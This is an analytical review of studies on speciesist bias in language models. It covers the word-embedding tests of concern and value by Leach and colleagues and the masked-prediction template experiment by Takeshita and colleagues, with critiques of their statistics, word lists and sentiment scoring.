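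This changes the claim from one about meaning to one about causes. Arandjelović is right that "cute" does not mean "more valuable", and a word vector close to "cute" is not a moral ranking. But Hagendorff and colleagues could still be right that thousands of such descriptions make it easier to neglect animals who are never described that way. Their tests don't show whether this happens, because they measured text and not its effect on readers. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026), which cites their study, likewise suggests that negative portrayals of animals by text-generating programs could lead people to harm or neglect animals over the long term.

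The later definition in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (2026) avoids part of the dispute. It treats speciesist bias as patterns in a model's output that reflect or reproduce discrimination by species, without assuming that the model has attitudes. Researchers using this definition don't have to show that a vector contains a judgement about worth, but they still have to connect the pattern with how people discriminate by species, and that connection is weak for "cute".

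Of the words in the three tests, those for mental abilities are the most plausibly connected to moral worth, because there is evidence that people are more reluctant to harm animals with minds. But the test that uses them has the weakest measurements. Psychologists usually study moral worth more directly, by asking people to choose between lives or to say how they feel about causing harm. Leach and colleagues review several such studies, including one in which people preferred self-driving cars that would swerve to save a human even if this killed a cat or dog. Calling a dog cute involves no such choice. Leach and colleagues used words for moral concern and value in their own embedding tests, so Arandjelović's argument about "cute" does not apply to those tests.

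## Moral concern and value in seven sets of embeddings: the study by Leach and colleagues

Leach and colleagues studied moral standing, the degree to which a being's interests count, in seven sets of embeddings. They compared names for humans and animals with words for concern and indifference, and with words for value and worthlessness. Humans and companion animals scored well above farmed animals on value. The gaps were smaller and less certain on concern, where farmed animals scored higher than popular wild animals such as dolphins.

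Unlike Hagendorff's adjective test, the study uses a word list for each end of the scale and reports error estimates. Its data and analysis script are public.

### Why concern and value instead of pleasantness

To study speciesism in language, Leach and colleagues focused on moral standing. Its usual signs, such as guilt about harming an animal or donations to help it, involve concern for a being and a judgement that it has value, so the researchers looked for words that express concern and value. They accept that describing some species more negatively than others, or as less intelligent, could also be speciesist, but they did not think either was the most typical or most clearly discriminatory form of speciesism.

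Leach and colleagues also ran the pleasantness test, because published word lists for it already existed, and reported the result in a footnote. Humans had the most positive associations, followed by companion animals, appealing wild animals, farmed animals and unappealing wild animals, although not every group differed significantly from the others.

For concern and value, Leach and colleagues started with a few seed words, then looked for words with similar meanings in WordNet, a database that links English words by sense.

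| List | Seed words | Examples of added words | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | care, concern, sympathy, compassion | aid, help, assist | 29 |
| Indifference | indifference, unconcerned, uncaring, apathy, disregard | neglect, detached, unaffectionate | 21 |
| Value | value, important, worth, significant | precious, priceless, cherish | 26 |
| Valueless | valueless, unimportant, worthless, insignificant | useless, inferior, deficient, lack | 25 |

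The final numbers count each grammatical form separately, so "help", "helps", "helping" and "helped" are four words. The expansion also changed what the concern list measures. The seed words mostly name attitudes, but 12 of the 29 final words are forms of "aid", "help" and "assist", which name actions.

### Seven models and five groups of names

Leach and colleagues downloaded four existing models and trained three new ones.

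| Model | Text | Program | Reported size in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet (general) | Websites, Wikipedia, news | fastText | 16 billion |
| Internet (news) | Google News | Word2Vec | 100 billion |
| Wikipedia and news | Wikipedia, news-agency reports | GloVe | 6 billion |
| Twitter | Tweets | GloVe | 2 billion |
| TV and film | Transcripts, 1938–2020 | fastText | 9 million |
| Books | Project Gutenberg, 1820–1922 | fastText | 44 million |
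| Speech | Telephone calls, parents talking with children | fastText | 11 million |

The last three are new, and together they contain less than a thousandth as much text as Google News. About 8 million of the 11 million words of speech come from conversations between parents and children, with the children just under three years old on average. The variety is useful, but the "everyday language" of the title includes a good deal of nineteenth-century prose and talk with toddlers.

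The names fall into five groups, which the researchers took mainly from earlier surveys of how much concern people feel for different animals:

- 34 words for humans, from "person" to "toddler"
- 10 for companion animals (cats, dogs and horses)
- 8 for appealing wild animals (dolphins, chimps, bears and kangaroos)
- 19 for farmed animals, which the study calls food animals (chickens, goats, sheep, pigs, turkeys, cows and ducks)
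- 11 for unappealing wild animals (snakes, snails, starfish, crocodiles, bats and frogs)

Leach and colleagues calculated the WEAT's association score for each name, with concern and indifference as the two attribute lists. They then divided each score by the standard deviation of the scores in the same model to put all the models on a common scale. They repeated both steps for value. Within each model, they used Cohen's d to compare two groups at a time.

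This gave seven values of d for every comparison, one per model. To combine them, the researchers used a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. It treats each model as a separate study and computes a weighted average:

pooled d = Σ w_i d_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1 / (v_i + τ²)

Here d_i is the effect in model i and v_i is its error variance, so precise results count for more. The term τ² is the estimated variance of the true effect across models. A large τ² makes the weights more equal and the final interval wider.

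### Humans and companion animals compared with the rest

In the table a positive number means that the first group scored higher. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Concern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over companion animals | 0.26 (-0.18 to 0.70) | 0.42 (0.08 to 0.77) |
| Humans over appealing wild animals | 0.86 (0.38 to 1.35) | 0.59 (0.15 to 1.02) |
| Humans over farmed animals | 0.58 (0.03 to 1.12) | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.37) |
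| Humans over unappealing wild animals | 0.83 (0.11 to 1.55) | 1.07 (0.56 to 1.58) |
| Companion over appealing wild animals | 0.79 (0.37 to 1.22) | 0.19 (-0.34 to 0.72) |
| Companion over farmed animals | 0.42 (0.04 to 0.80) | 0.75 (0.22 to 1.28) |
| Companion over unappealing wild animals | 0.70 (0.03 to 1.37) | 0.79 (0.21 to 1.37) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.04 means that the average human word scores higher than about 85 per cent of the words for farmed animals. For a d of 0.42, the figure is about 66 per cent. If there were no difference, it would be 50 per cent.

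Humans and companion animals did not differ reliably on concern, but this does not show that English treats them alike. The interval reaches 0.70, well above the 0.42 that separates companion from farmed animals. The WEAT is also badly suited to showing that there is no difference. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that its effect size can be zero even when individual words lean strongly one way or the other, because opposite leanings within a group cancel out.

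### Farmed animals score above dolphins on concern

Farmed animals scored higher on concern than appealing wild animals, with a d of 0.36 (interval 0.04 to 0.67). Appealing wild animals scored higher on value by an estimated 0.44, but the interval just includes zero (-0.03 to 0.91). Farmed and unappealing wild animals did not differ reliably on either measure.

The Hagendorff study left open whether the contrast is between farmed animals and the others or between pets and the others. These results fit the second reading better. Companion animals stand out, while farmed animals score about as low as snakes and frogs. If farming itself gave animals an especially low place in the language, farmed animals should have scored lowest.

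Leach and colleagues suggest that the two measures capture different kinds of moral standing. Concern may come from social relationships, which people have with pets, and value from qualities such as intelligence or beauty, which people admire in dolphins. That would explain why companion animals score higher than appealing wild animals on concern but not on value. It doesn't explain as well why pigs and chickens attract more concern than chimps, since few people have relationships with pigs.

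A more mundane explanation is that the concern list partly measures which animals people look after. The groups' distance from humans on concern rises from 0.26 for companion animals to 0.58 for farmed animals, and to 0.83 and 0.86 for the two wild groups. This is roughly the order of how much daily care people give them, from most to least. A farmer who feeds and doctors a calf is caring for it in the practical sense, even if he later sends it to slaughter, while wild dolphins get no such care.

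The wild group also has awkward names. "Bear" is a common verb, and in vectors that ignore capital letters "bears" and "dolphins" include two American football teams. With only four species in the group, such meanings could easily move its average. (The other lists have the same trouble with "turkey", "duck" and "bat", but they are longer.)

### Worthless objects as a benchmark

For scale, Leach and colleagues also scored 12 words for things they regard as worthless, such as "rubble", "junk", "dust", "trash" and "garbage". Humans scored higher than these objects by 1.30 on concern (0.44 to 2.15) and by 1.35 on value (0.77 to 1.92).

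The gap between humans and farmed animals is a little under half the gap between humans and objects on concern (d = 0.58) and about three quarters of it on value (d = 1.04). Taken at face value, these effect sizes put farmed animals much closer to objects such as rubbish than to people on the value scale. The comparison is rough, because each d is calculated with a different standard deviation and the article reports no direct test of animals against objects.

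The objects are also an imperfect baseline for low value. "Junk" and "rubbish" are nearly synonyms of "worthless", so they should lie close to the valueless list whatever English speakers think of objects in general. "Stone" is biased towards the value list, because people write about precious stones and "precious" is on that list. Ordinary objects such as chairs and spoons would have been more informative. If farmed animals scored no higher than furniture, we would learn something about their moral standing that we cannot learn by comparing them with garbage.

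### How certain the numbers are

The confidence intervals leave out part of the uncertainty, although they look like a clear advance on the Hagendorff study. A meta-analysis assumes that its studies are independent, like clinical trials that each recruit their own patients, but here all seven models use the same names. If something general about the word "goat" gives it an odd vector, the oddity will turn up in several models, and the meta-analysis will treat it as new evidence each time.

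The possible size of this problem can be worked out from the number of names. For a single model with 10 companion and 19 farmed words, the standard formula gives an interval of about -0.35 to 1.19 around an effect of 0.42. If the peculiarities of the names were identical in every model, pooling seven models would not narrow that interval. The published interval of 0.04 to 0.80 is based on the assumption that they are unrelated. The correct interval lies somewhere between these two, so the concern gap between companion and farmed animals could well be zero. The value gap between humans and farmed animals stays above zero even if the peculiarities are identical, with an interval of about 0.44 to 1.64. Both calculations are still generous, since they count "pig" and "pigs" as separate evidence.

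Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object to another step in tests of this kind: averaging many cosines into one score per word and treating that score as a single observation, which discards the variation among the cosines. They show that unbiased artificial data can easily produce results similar to published ones. They propose a hierarchical model that keeps the separate cosines and estimates the uncertainty at each level. When they applied it to lists for religion, gender and race, the results were less clear-cut than the single-number scores had suggested.

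The study was also not designed to detect effects as small as some of those it reports. Leach and colleagues calculated beforehand that they had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.60 to 0.95, depending on the size of the groups. They assumed that only 20 per cent of the variation between models would reflect real differences. The actual figure ranged from 14 to 84 per cent, which reduces the power further for some comparisons. Significant results from underpowered tests tend to exaggerate the true effect.

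There were also 14 planned comparisons, and the article describes no correction for their number. A strict correction would divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by 14, giving about 0.36 per cent. Of the four comparisons between farmed animals and either humans or companion animals, only the one placing humans above farmed animals on value would pass. The one placing companion animals above farmed animals on value would narrowly fail, with a p-value of 0.5 per cent. This correction is stricter than necessary because the comparisons overlap, but the two results on concern, with p-values of 3.1 and 3.8 per cent, would be unlikely to pass under any correction.

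Half of the companion animal comparisons varied significantly between models. Leach and colleagues found no pattern in this variation to suggest that either form of speciesism was stronger in, say, films than in tweets, and they decline to draw conclusions about particular media. Elsewhere in the discussion they are less careful, and write that their hypotheses "were confirmed across conversation, TV, films, books, and the Internet". A pooled average above zero does not establish that, because it could come from a large effect in some models and none in others.

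### "Care" and "help" describe what people do

An embedding does not record who does what to whom. "The woman cared for the dog" places both "woman" and "dog" near "cared", although only the dog receives care. Human words may therefore lie close to the concern list because humans receive concern or because they show it, and only receiving concern is relevant to moral standing.

The indifference list removes some of this problem, because words like "apathetic" and "uncaring" also apply only to people. But the concern list contains 12 words for practical help, and the indifference list has no matching words for obstruction. The same ambiguity favors dogs over pigs, since guide dogs and police dogs help people and pigs rarely do.

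Another complication is that 16 of the 34 human words name children or teenagers. "Child care" and "infant care" are set phrases for a service, so they should pull "child" and "infant" towards "care" regardless of how English speakers view the moral standing of humans in general. Repeating the test without these 16 words would show how much of the human lead depends on them.

The word "neglect" creates an error in the opposite direction. Newspapers report neglect when they disapprove of it, and the victims are typically children, dogs and horses, not wild animals such as frogs. A story that expresses concern for neglected horses therefore moves "horse" towards the indifference list.

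The value words also have problems, but these weaken the main result less. "Valuable" and "worth" often refer to money, including the price of farmed animals. That should raise the score of farmed animals, yet they still scored far below humans and companion animals. A few words on the valueless list could lower their scores, because "deficient", "deficiency" and "lack" are common in writing about animal feed. On balance, the value result is more convincing than the concern result. However, it puts the groups in much the same order as the pleasantness result in the footnote, so it may reflect a general liking for some animals more than a specific judgement about moral worth.

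Leach and colleagues read the correlation of 0.60 between the concern and value scores as a sign that both reflect moral standing. But two measures can also correlate because they share a flaw. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a paper on turning embeddings into valid social measures, treats this as the main thing to rule out and recommends testing whether nuisance variables such as topic or style explain the scores. Here the obvious candidates are pleasantness and word frequency. A later study of historical books, *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023), gives another reason for doubt, since it found that animals scored higher on a similar concern index than marginalised people did.

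### Different words can give a different answer

The most direct criticism of the WEAT comes from Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. They showed that changing the attribute words can easily reverse the result. In one example, "dog" was more male than "cat" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "manly" and "womanly". Both effect sizes were 2, the maximum, although the second came from a difference of only 0.001.

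That is an extreme case, with one word in every set. Lists of 21 to 29 words protect much better against a single odd choice, but not against a slant that runs through a whole list, such as the emphasis on practical help. Antoniak and Mimno recommend repeating a measurement with alternative lists for the same concept, since shuffling tests cover only the words the researcher has already chosen. A simple version here would split the concern list into attitudes ("sympathy", "compassion") and actions ("aid", "assist"). If farmed animals score higher than dolphins only on the actions, the explanation from animal husbandry would be right.

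Ethayarajh and his co-authors also proved that the WEAT works properly only if the two sets of attribute words are equally common. Take a name w and two attribute words, x and y. The score is

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (1/|w|) × (w·x/|x| − w·y/|y|)

Suppose the corpus links the name equally to "help" and "apathy", so that the dot products w·x and w·y are the same. The score is still zero only if the vectors for "help" and "apathy" have the same length, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Gender lists usually meet this condition because "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. The concern and indifference lists clearly do not, because words like "help" and "care" are more frequent than words like "apathy" and "unaffectionate".

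In that calculation, the longer vector for "help" lowers its cosine, which would push names towards indifference. The clustering of frequent words that van Loon and colleagues described could instead favour the study's hypotheses. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText vectors on Wikipedia, then shuffled all the words in the text at random and trained the vectors again. Shuffling destroys every real association and leaves only the frequencies. Frequent words still ended up close together in all three models, including GloVe.

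They then deleted sentences containing "he" until the word was about a thousand times rarer, while "she" stayed almost as common. In GloVe, frequent words such as "war" and "battle" could look more female than "hostess" after this change. The remaining sentences used those words in the same way, so the shift came only from the frequency of "he".

As in Hagendorff's adjective test, the human words have the advantage of being common, and here "care" and "important" are also more common than "uncaring" and "unimportant". Frequency could therefore help to put humans ahead on both measures, and dogs ahead of goats. The 2022 article reports no control for this. Leach and colleagues could check it most easily by retraining their own three models on shuffled text and repeating the whole test. Any lead humans kept would be an artefact.

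Another option is to count how often words occur together instead of using vectors. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tried a measure based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. They found no clear dependence on word frequency, only a slight male skew throughout. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) keeps the WEAT but proposes transforming the word vectors before the test to spread them out, since they tend to crowd into a few directions.

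However, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (2023), a review in the same journal issue as the animal study, concludes that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. It cites studies in which familiar social biases appear in the vectors and change along with real discrimination. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that the field has no agreed standard for the evidence a measure needs before people trust it. Researchers can compare the vectors for race and gender with decades of surveys and hiring data, but they have barely begun to make such comparisons for animals. The animal study's results do broadly agree with surveys in which people favour humans and pets, which counts in its favour.

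### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Leach and colleagues do not claim that these patterns in language cause people to value some animals less. They mention indirect evidence that people learn from which words occur together, but say this is not enough to establish causation. They think their results probably generalise across English, given the range of sources, but call for larger sets of validated animal names and tests in other languages.

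They also note that speciesism may appear outside word associations, in metaphor or in grammar, as when a writer calls an animal "it" instead of "he" or "she". Their method is poorly suited to detecting this because it ignores the structure of the sentence around a word.

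## Words that BERT and related models predict for animals: the template experiment by Takeshita and colleagues

In 2022, Takeshita and colleagues tested how the grammar around an animal's name, which word embeddings leave out, affects the words that masked language models predict. They gave four models sentences such as "She is a pig who is ___" and "This is a pig which is ___", and recorded which words became more probable when the sentence referred to the animal as an object. For chickens, pigs and turkeys, these words included "slaughtered", "harvested" and "dried". The words for cats, dogs and foxes were different, but not always more favorable.

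The idea comes from the writer Joan Dunayer, who argues that English treats animals as objects by referring to them with "it" or "which", and that words such as "harvest" and "process" hide the cruelty of slaughter. Takeshita and colleagues expected that changing the pronoun would affect predictions for farmed animals differently from those for dogs and cats, which people more often call "he" or "she".

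### Forty-six names and eight sentences

The researchers chose the animals from an online A–Z list, keeping only one-word names that occur more than 20,000 times in English Wikipedia. This left 46 names, from "horse" (194,363 occurrences) to "molly", an aquarium fish (21,353). The 46 include "human", which serves as a comparison.

A fixed rule like this protects against the hand-picking that weakens the Hagendorff study, but it also lets in words that are frequent because of their other meanings. "Turkey" comes second with 187,079 occurrences, well ahead of "dog", surely because of the country. "Newfoundland", "persian" and "bombay" are on the list as breeds of dog and cat, while "goat" is missing.

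Two of the models were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each with about 334 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The other two were smaller models based on BERT. DistilBERT, with 65 million parameters, was trained to imitate BERT, and ALBERT, with 18 million, reuses the same parameters in several layers. BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT were trained on Wikipedia and a collection of unpublished books. RoBERTa's training text also included news, web pages and stories.

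Takeshita and colleagues put each name into eight sentences. Two use wording for humans, beginning with "she" or "he" and continuing with "who". The other six use wording for objects, combining "this", "that" or "it" with "which" or "that", as in "It is a pig that is ___".

### From probabilities to a tree of animals

For each animal, the researchers averaged the probability of every word w over the six object sentences, giving p_o(w), and over the two human sentences, giving p_h(w). They then took the logarithm of the ratio:

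r(w) = log [p_o(w) / p_h(w)]

A positive value means that the object sentences make the word more probable, and a negative value means that the human sentences do. Two filters follow. The first removes words whose average probability is below chance in both kinds of sentence, where chance is 1 divided by the number of words in the vocabulary. The second removes words whose ratio is unremarkable for that model. It uses the z-score

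z(w) = (r(w) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of the log ratios and σ is their standard deviation. A word stays only if its z-score is at least 1.96 in either direction.

In an example with invented probabilities for "pig", the word "slaughtered" has probabilities of 0.010, 0.014, 0.008, 0.012, 0.006 and 0.010 in the six object sentences, an average of 0.010. In the two human sentences it has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003, an average of 0.0002. The ratio of the averages is 50, and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If μ is 0.2 and σ is 1.5, the z-score is about 2.5, so the word stays. The table adds three other words and assumes a vocabulary of 30,000, which gives a chance level of about 0.000033.

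| Word | Object sentences | Human sentences | Log ratio | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slaughtered | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 3.9 | 2.5 | kept |
| clumsy | 0.0001 | 0.006 | -4.1 | -2.9 | kept |
| dead | 0.020 | 0.025 | -0.2 | -0.3 | dropped, little change |
| quartz | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 | 4.6 | 2.9 | dropped, too rare |

In statistics, 1.96 marks off the outer 5 per cent of a bell curve, but here it is not a test of significance. The researchers say they chose it by experiment. Because the cut-off depends on the spread of the ratios, some words will usually pass it even if the pronouns make almost no difference.

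The next step compares animals. If S_i is the set of words kept for animal i, the overlap between two animals is

overlap(i, j) = number of words in both S_i and S_j / size of the smaller set

Suppose "pig" has 40 words, "cow" has 50 and they share 30. Their overlap is 30/40, or 0.75, and their distance is 1 - 0.75, or 0.25. If "dog" has 60 words and shares 12 with "pig" and 15 with "cow", its distance from each is 0.7. A clustering program then joins the two closest animals, "pig" and "cow", into a group and adds "dog" at its average distance from that group. It repeats this until all 46 names are in one tree.

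As the paper describes it, the overlap counts words from both kinds of sentence. The words BERT tends to predict in human sentences are much the same for every species ("sarcastic", "mute" and "clumsy" recur), so part of any overlap is unrelated to how people use the animal.

### Farmed animals cluster in BERT and RoBERTa

On BERT's tree, "cow", "chicken", "pig", "turkey", "duck", "deer" and "sheep" appear in a row. On RoBERTa's, "chicken", "cow", "sheep" and "pig" are neighbours, and so are "horse", "dog" and "cat". The other two farmed birds are apart from the farmed animals on RoBERTa's tree, with "turkey" next to "crane" and "duck" between "bear" and "tiger".

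The results are less orderly for the smaller models. DistilBERT places "turkey", "chicken" and "cow" beside "horse" and "dog", but "sheep", "pig" and "duck" between "cat" and "rabbit". In ALBERT's results, the farmed animals are scattered among penguins, rats and snakes.

Takeshita and colleagues suggest that the smaller models are worse at predicting hidden words. They tested this on 1,000 sentences, using a score where lower is better. BERT scored 1.062, RoBERTa 1.105, DistilBERT 1.109 and ALBERT 1.113. This might explain why BERT did best, but RoBERTa scored almost the same as DistilBERT, and the researchers accept that the score cannot explain RoBERTa's clusters.

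Takeshita and colleagues judged the clusters by looking at coloured labels on the trees and reported no measure of how well the colours separate. Names next to each other on such a tree are not always close in distance, because its branches can be rotated without changing any distance. Shuffling the labels "farmed", "companion" and "other" many times would have shown how often groups this neat arise by chance.

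Even a perfect cluster would show only that a model treats farmed animals alike. To find out whether it treats them badly, we need to look at the words it predicts for them.

### "Slaughtered", "harvested" and "dried"

The table gives the five words that rose most in the object sentences for eight of the names. The asterisks are in the paper.

| Name | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| chicken | slaughtered, f\*\*ked, stamped, reproduced, ripe | dried, freshwater, semen, polled, harvested |
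| pig | f\*\*ked, stamped, slaughtered, reproduced, sin | polled, dried, harvested, yielded, peeled |
| turkey | stamped, slaughtered, beef, ripe, viable | dried, processed, ground, slaughtered, cached |
| cat | f\*\*ked, f\*\*king, reproduced, violated, ripe | terrestrial, armoured, netted, scaled, predatory |
| dog | f\*\*ked, f\*\*king, struck, violated, committed | terrestrial, itself, predatory, defined, armoured |
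| horse | f\*\*ked, sin, violated, stamped, ripe | clicking, enough, beat, it, right |
| fox | f\*\*ked, happening, waking, calling, ours | polled, invasive, Madagascar, pictured, extant |
| human | ourselves, worth, ours, yours, our | extant, extinct, ours, yours, edible |

The clearest pattern is in BERT's use of "slaughtered". Of the 46 names, only buffalo, chicken, cow, pig, rabbit and turkey have the word among their top five predictions. English speakers commonly eat about ten of the animals named (those six plus deer, duck, fish and sheep). If the six names had been picked at random, the probability that all of them would be among those ten is roughly 1 in 45,000. This overstates the strength of the evidence, since similar animals tend to get similar predictions and another reader might count more of the animals as commonly eaten, but chance is not a plausible explanation.

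RoBERTa's top five predictions include "harvested" for chicken, deer, molly, pig, pike, rabbit and sheep. People farm, hunt or catch all of these for food except the molly. DistilBERT's top five include "edible" for chicken, cow, duck, pig, turkey and buffalo, but also for bear and wolf. None of the four models has "slaughtered", "harvested" or "edible" in its top five for dog, cat or horse.

These are instrumental associations, and they are the best evidence in the experiment that the models distinguish farmed from companion animals.

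The rankings do not show how likely a model is to produce a word. The group's 2021 paper reports those probabilities for RoBERTa, using the same eight sentences with six names of farmed animals. "Dried" ranked first because its probability was about 410 times higher in object sentences than in human ones, but it was still only 0.0002 in object sentences. "Slaughtered" ranked fourteenth, with a ratio of about 130, although its probability in object sentences was higher, at 0.011. Ranking by ratio therefore favours words that are rare in one kind of sentence and almost impossible in the other, so a top-five list can leave out a more important word.

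### Swearwords, "ripe" cats and "edible" humans

In BERT, sexual swearwords appear in the top five predictions for 21 of the 46 animal names, including dog, cat, horse, fox, mouse and swan, but not turkey. "Violated" appears only for cat, dog and horse. Judged by these words alone, BERT's predictions are worse for companion animals than for farmed ones, which doesn't fit a simple account of prejudice against farmed animals. The other three models have none of these swearwords in their top fives, so the pattern probably comes from something specific to BERT.

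The models also predict words that look like food vocabulary for animals that aren't farmed. Takeshita and colleagues mark "ripe" as possibly harmful because it suggests food, but BERT predicts it for cat, horse and beetle as well as for chicken, cow and turkey. RoBERTa ranks "edible" in the top five for human, mouse, molly and persian, but not for any farmed animal. "Dried" appears for 17 names, including bat, rat, snail and snake. "Polled" is a farming term for cattle without horns, but RoBERTa predicts it for foxes, wolves and lions.

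In the full lists, only some words, mainly "slaughtered" and "harvested", separate animals that people eat from animals that they don't. "Ripe" and "dried" do not, so they are weaker evidence that the models treat chickens and pigs as meat than the rows for those two animals alone would suggest.

The human sentences raise a similar problem. Takeshita and colleagues noticed that many of the words predicted in them describe unattractive traits, such as "sarcastic" and "clumsy", and took this as a sign that the models treat animals negatively even when the sentence refers to them as persons. They argue that the template itself does not produce such words, because "human" has few of them. This is true of RoBERTa, which completes the sentence about a human mostly with ages, such as "nineteen". But BERT's top five words for "human" are "bisexual", "Ninja", "sarcastic", "blonde" and "lesbian", and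 three of these are also in its top five for "dog". So in BERT, the template does seem to produce much of the list regardless of species.

### The sentiment test

Takeshita and colleagues also tested whether the object sentences had more negative words overall than the human sentences. They scored all the selected words with VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of text. They expected a higher share of negative words in the object sentences, but found this only in BERT. In RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT, the share was higher in the human sentences. In every model, most words scored as neutral, and the object sentences had more neutral words than the human ones.

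The researchers suggest that VADER itself may have a speciesist bias, because it counts "killed" as negative but "slaughtered" as neutral. The way its word list was compiled points to a more ordinary explanation. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) describe starting with over 9,000 candidates from older lists of emotional words, emoticons and internet slang. Ten people rated each one from -4 to +4, and the list kept only the roughly 7,500 with a nonzero average and reasonable agreement between raters.

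A word that the raters found exactly neutral is therefore not on the list. In the version of the program that Hutto, Klein and colleagues maintain for the NLTK language toolkit, any word missing from the list scores 0. So the neutral score for "slaughtered" most likely means that the word is missing, either because nobody proposed it or because it failed the filters. The score doesn't imply that anyone judged slaughter to be harmless. The omission might still reflect how little the makers of such lists think about animals, but we can't tell from the score alone.

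The gap matters more in this experiment than in most because "slaughtered" is the word that best separates farmed animals from the rest. Swearwords are also a problem, because the NLTK version treats "f\*\*king" as an intensifier, like "very", and scores it 0 on its own.

A later paper, *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, reports speciesist bias in the human annotations of datasets used to evaluate language models, so it is reasonable to worry about bias in such tools. But even a corrected VADER would not fully support the hypothesis. "Harvested", "processed" and "dried" are neutral words in most contexts, and a good sentiment program should score them that way. Words for personality, such as "jealous", "selfish" and "lonely", are much more emotional, and the models predict these words alongside "she", "he" and "who". The test looked for pejorative associations, but the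 word lists had mainly shown instrumental ones. The result makes sense if writers use flat, technical language about animals they treat as material. This fits Horta's view that speciesism does not require hostility.

The 2021 paper had reported much more negative results. The researchers used the plain sentence "A pig is ___", took the ten most probable words for each of the six names, and scored the resulting sentences with a program from Google. Before scoring, they replaced the animal's name with "person", as in "A person is slaughtered", so that the name could not affect the rating. The program rated more than half of the sentences negative. Of the 60 sentences from each model, it rated only seven from BERT and five from RoBERTa positive.

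That design avoids the problem with "slaughtered", but it has no comparison group. Without the same figures for "dog" or "human", a high share of negative words could just be what the models predict after "A ... is". The two tests also score different things, since the earlier one used the most likely words and the later one used the words that changed most between sentences. So neither paper provides good evidence that the models express more dislike for farmed animals than for others.

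### What a difference between sentences cannot detect

In the invented example, "dead" was twice as probable as "slaughtered" in the object sentences, but the method dropped "dead" because it was about as probable in the human sentences. The method would drop any association that doesn't depend on the pronoun. If a model completed every sentence about pigs with "dirty", whichever pronoun came first, the experiment would not detect this well-known stereotype. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

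The experiment also mixes two questions. The first is whether a model associates slaughter more strongly with "pig" than with "dog", and the second is whether "which" strengthens that association compared with "who". The log ratio directly measures only the second. "Slaughtered" could have the same ratio for both animals even if it were a hundred times more probable for pigs. Comparing the word's probability in the object sentences across all 46 names would answer the first question, but the paper does not give those probabilities. Such confusion is common in this field. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 bias tests that use prompts and templates, and found that researchers frequently left unclear what a test was meant to measure, or used a design that did not match their aim.

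The sentences also differ in more than one way. Going from "She is a pig who is" to "It is a pig which is" changes both pronouns and removes the animal's sex. The mention of sex probably explains why the human sentences attract so many words about gender and sexuality, such as "lesbian" and "princess". Mixed sentences like "She is a pig which is ___" would help to separate the effects, although they sound odd and a model may handle them badly. It would also help to test ordinary objects. If "This is a table which is ___" attracted words like "stamped" and "processed", those words would come from the sentence pattern and would not be evidence about pigs.

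### Names with more than one meaning

For several names, the predicted words clearly fit a meaning other than the animal. BERT completes the object sentences about a crane with "loading", "rotating" and "overhead", and those about a seal with "stamped", "forged" and "void". For "tang", a fish, it predicts "nasal" and "consonant", apparently because a tang can be a sharp sound. RoBERTa's predictions for "newfoundland" include "Antarctica" and "wetlands", and ALBERT's for "mouse" include "kernel" and "xml". Takeshita and colleagues kept such names because they could not know in advance which meanings a model's predictions would reflect. These names add noise to the trees and may have moved some animals out of their groups.

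None of the top words that BERT and RoBERTa predict for "turkey" concerns a country, although the country is the more common meaning and accounts for much of the word's frequency in Wikipedia. The article "a" and the lower-case spelling probably help to exclude that meaning. The bird sense is also ambiguous, because "a turkey" can be a living animal or a roast, and "chicken" has the same double meaning.

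The pronouns may determine whether "turkey" means the bird or its meat. Nobody refers to a roast as "she" or "who", so sentences with human pronouns almost force the reader to think of a living bird, while "This is a turkey which is ___" easily describes meat. If a model makes the same distinction, "dried" and "ground" become more probable in the second case because the sentence is now about meat, not because the model is describing the same animal more harshly. One could reply that using a single word for an animal and its flesh is itself a form of instrumental association, but this usage belongs to English and not to the models in particular.

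Pigs and cows provide a partial check on whether the association with slaughter and processing depends on an animal's name also being a food name, because English calls their meat pork and beef. The association still appears for both animals. BERT predicts "slaughtered" for both, and RoBERTa predicts "dried" for both and "harvested" for pigs.

The human sentences are also ambiguous, though this is easier to overlook. People call a coward a chicken and a greedy man a pig, so "He is a pig who is ___" may well be about a man. RoBERTa's words for "pig" in these sentences include "selfish" and "arrogant". In 2021, its words for the six farmed animals included "divorced", "lawyer" and "journalist", which fit people better than livestock. For some animal names, the experiment may therefore compare descriptions of meat with descriptions of people, rather than two ways of describing a living animal.

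### How much depends on the wording

A grammatical error in the template may have affected some of the results. The sentences as published put "a" before every name, but two of the 46 names, "eagle" and "elephant", need "an". RoBERTa's top five predictions for both include "achievable", "warranted" and "irreversible", which are in the top five for no other name. The two names are also next to each other on its tree, although the animals have little else in common. The same three words appear in RoBERTa's 2021 results, where one of the six names was "cattle", which cannot follow "a" either. If the researchers did leave the article unchanged, the grammatical error affected these predictions more than the species did.

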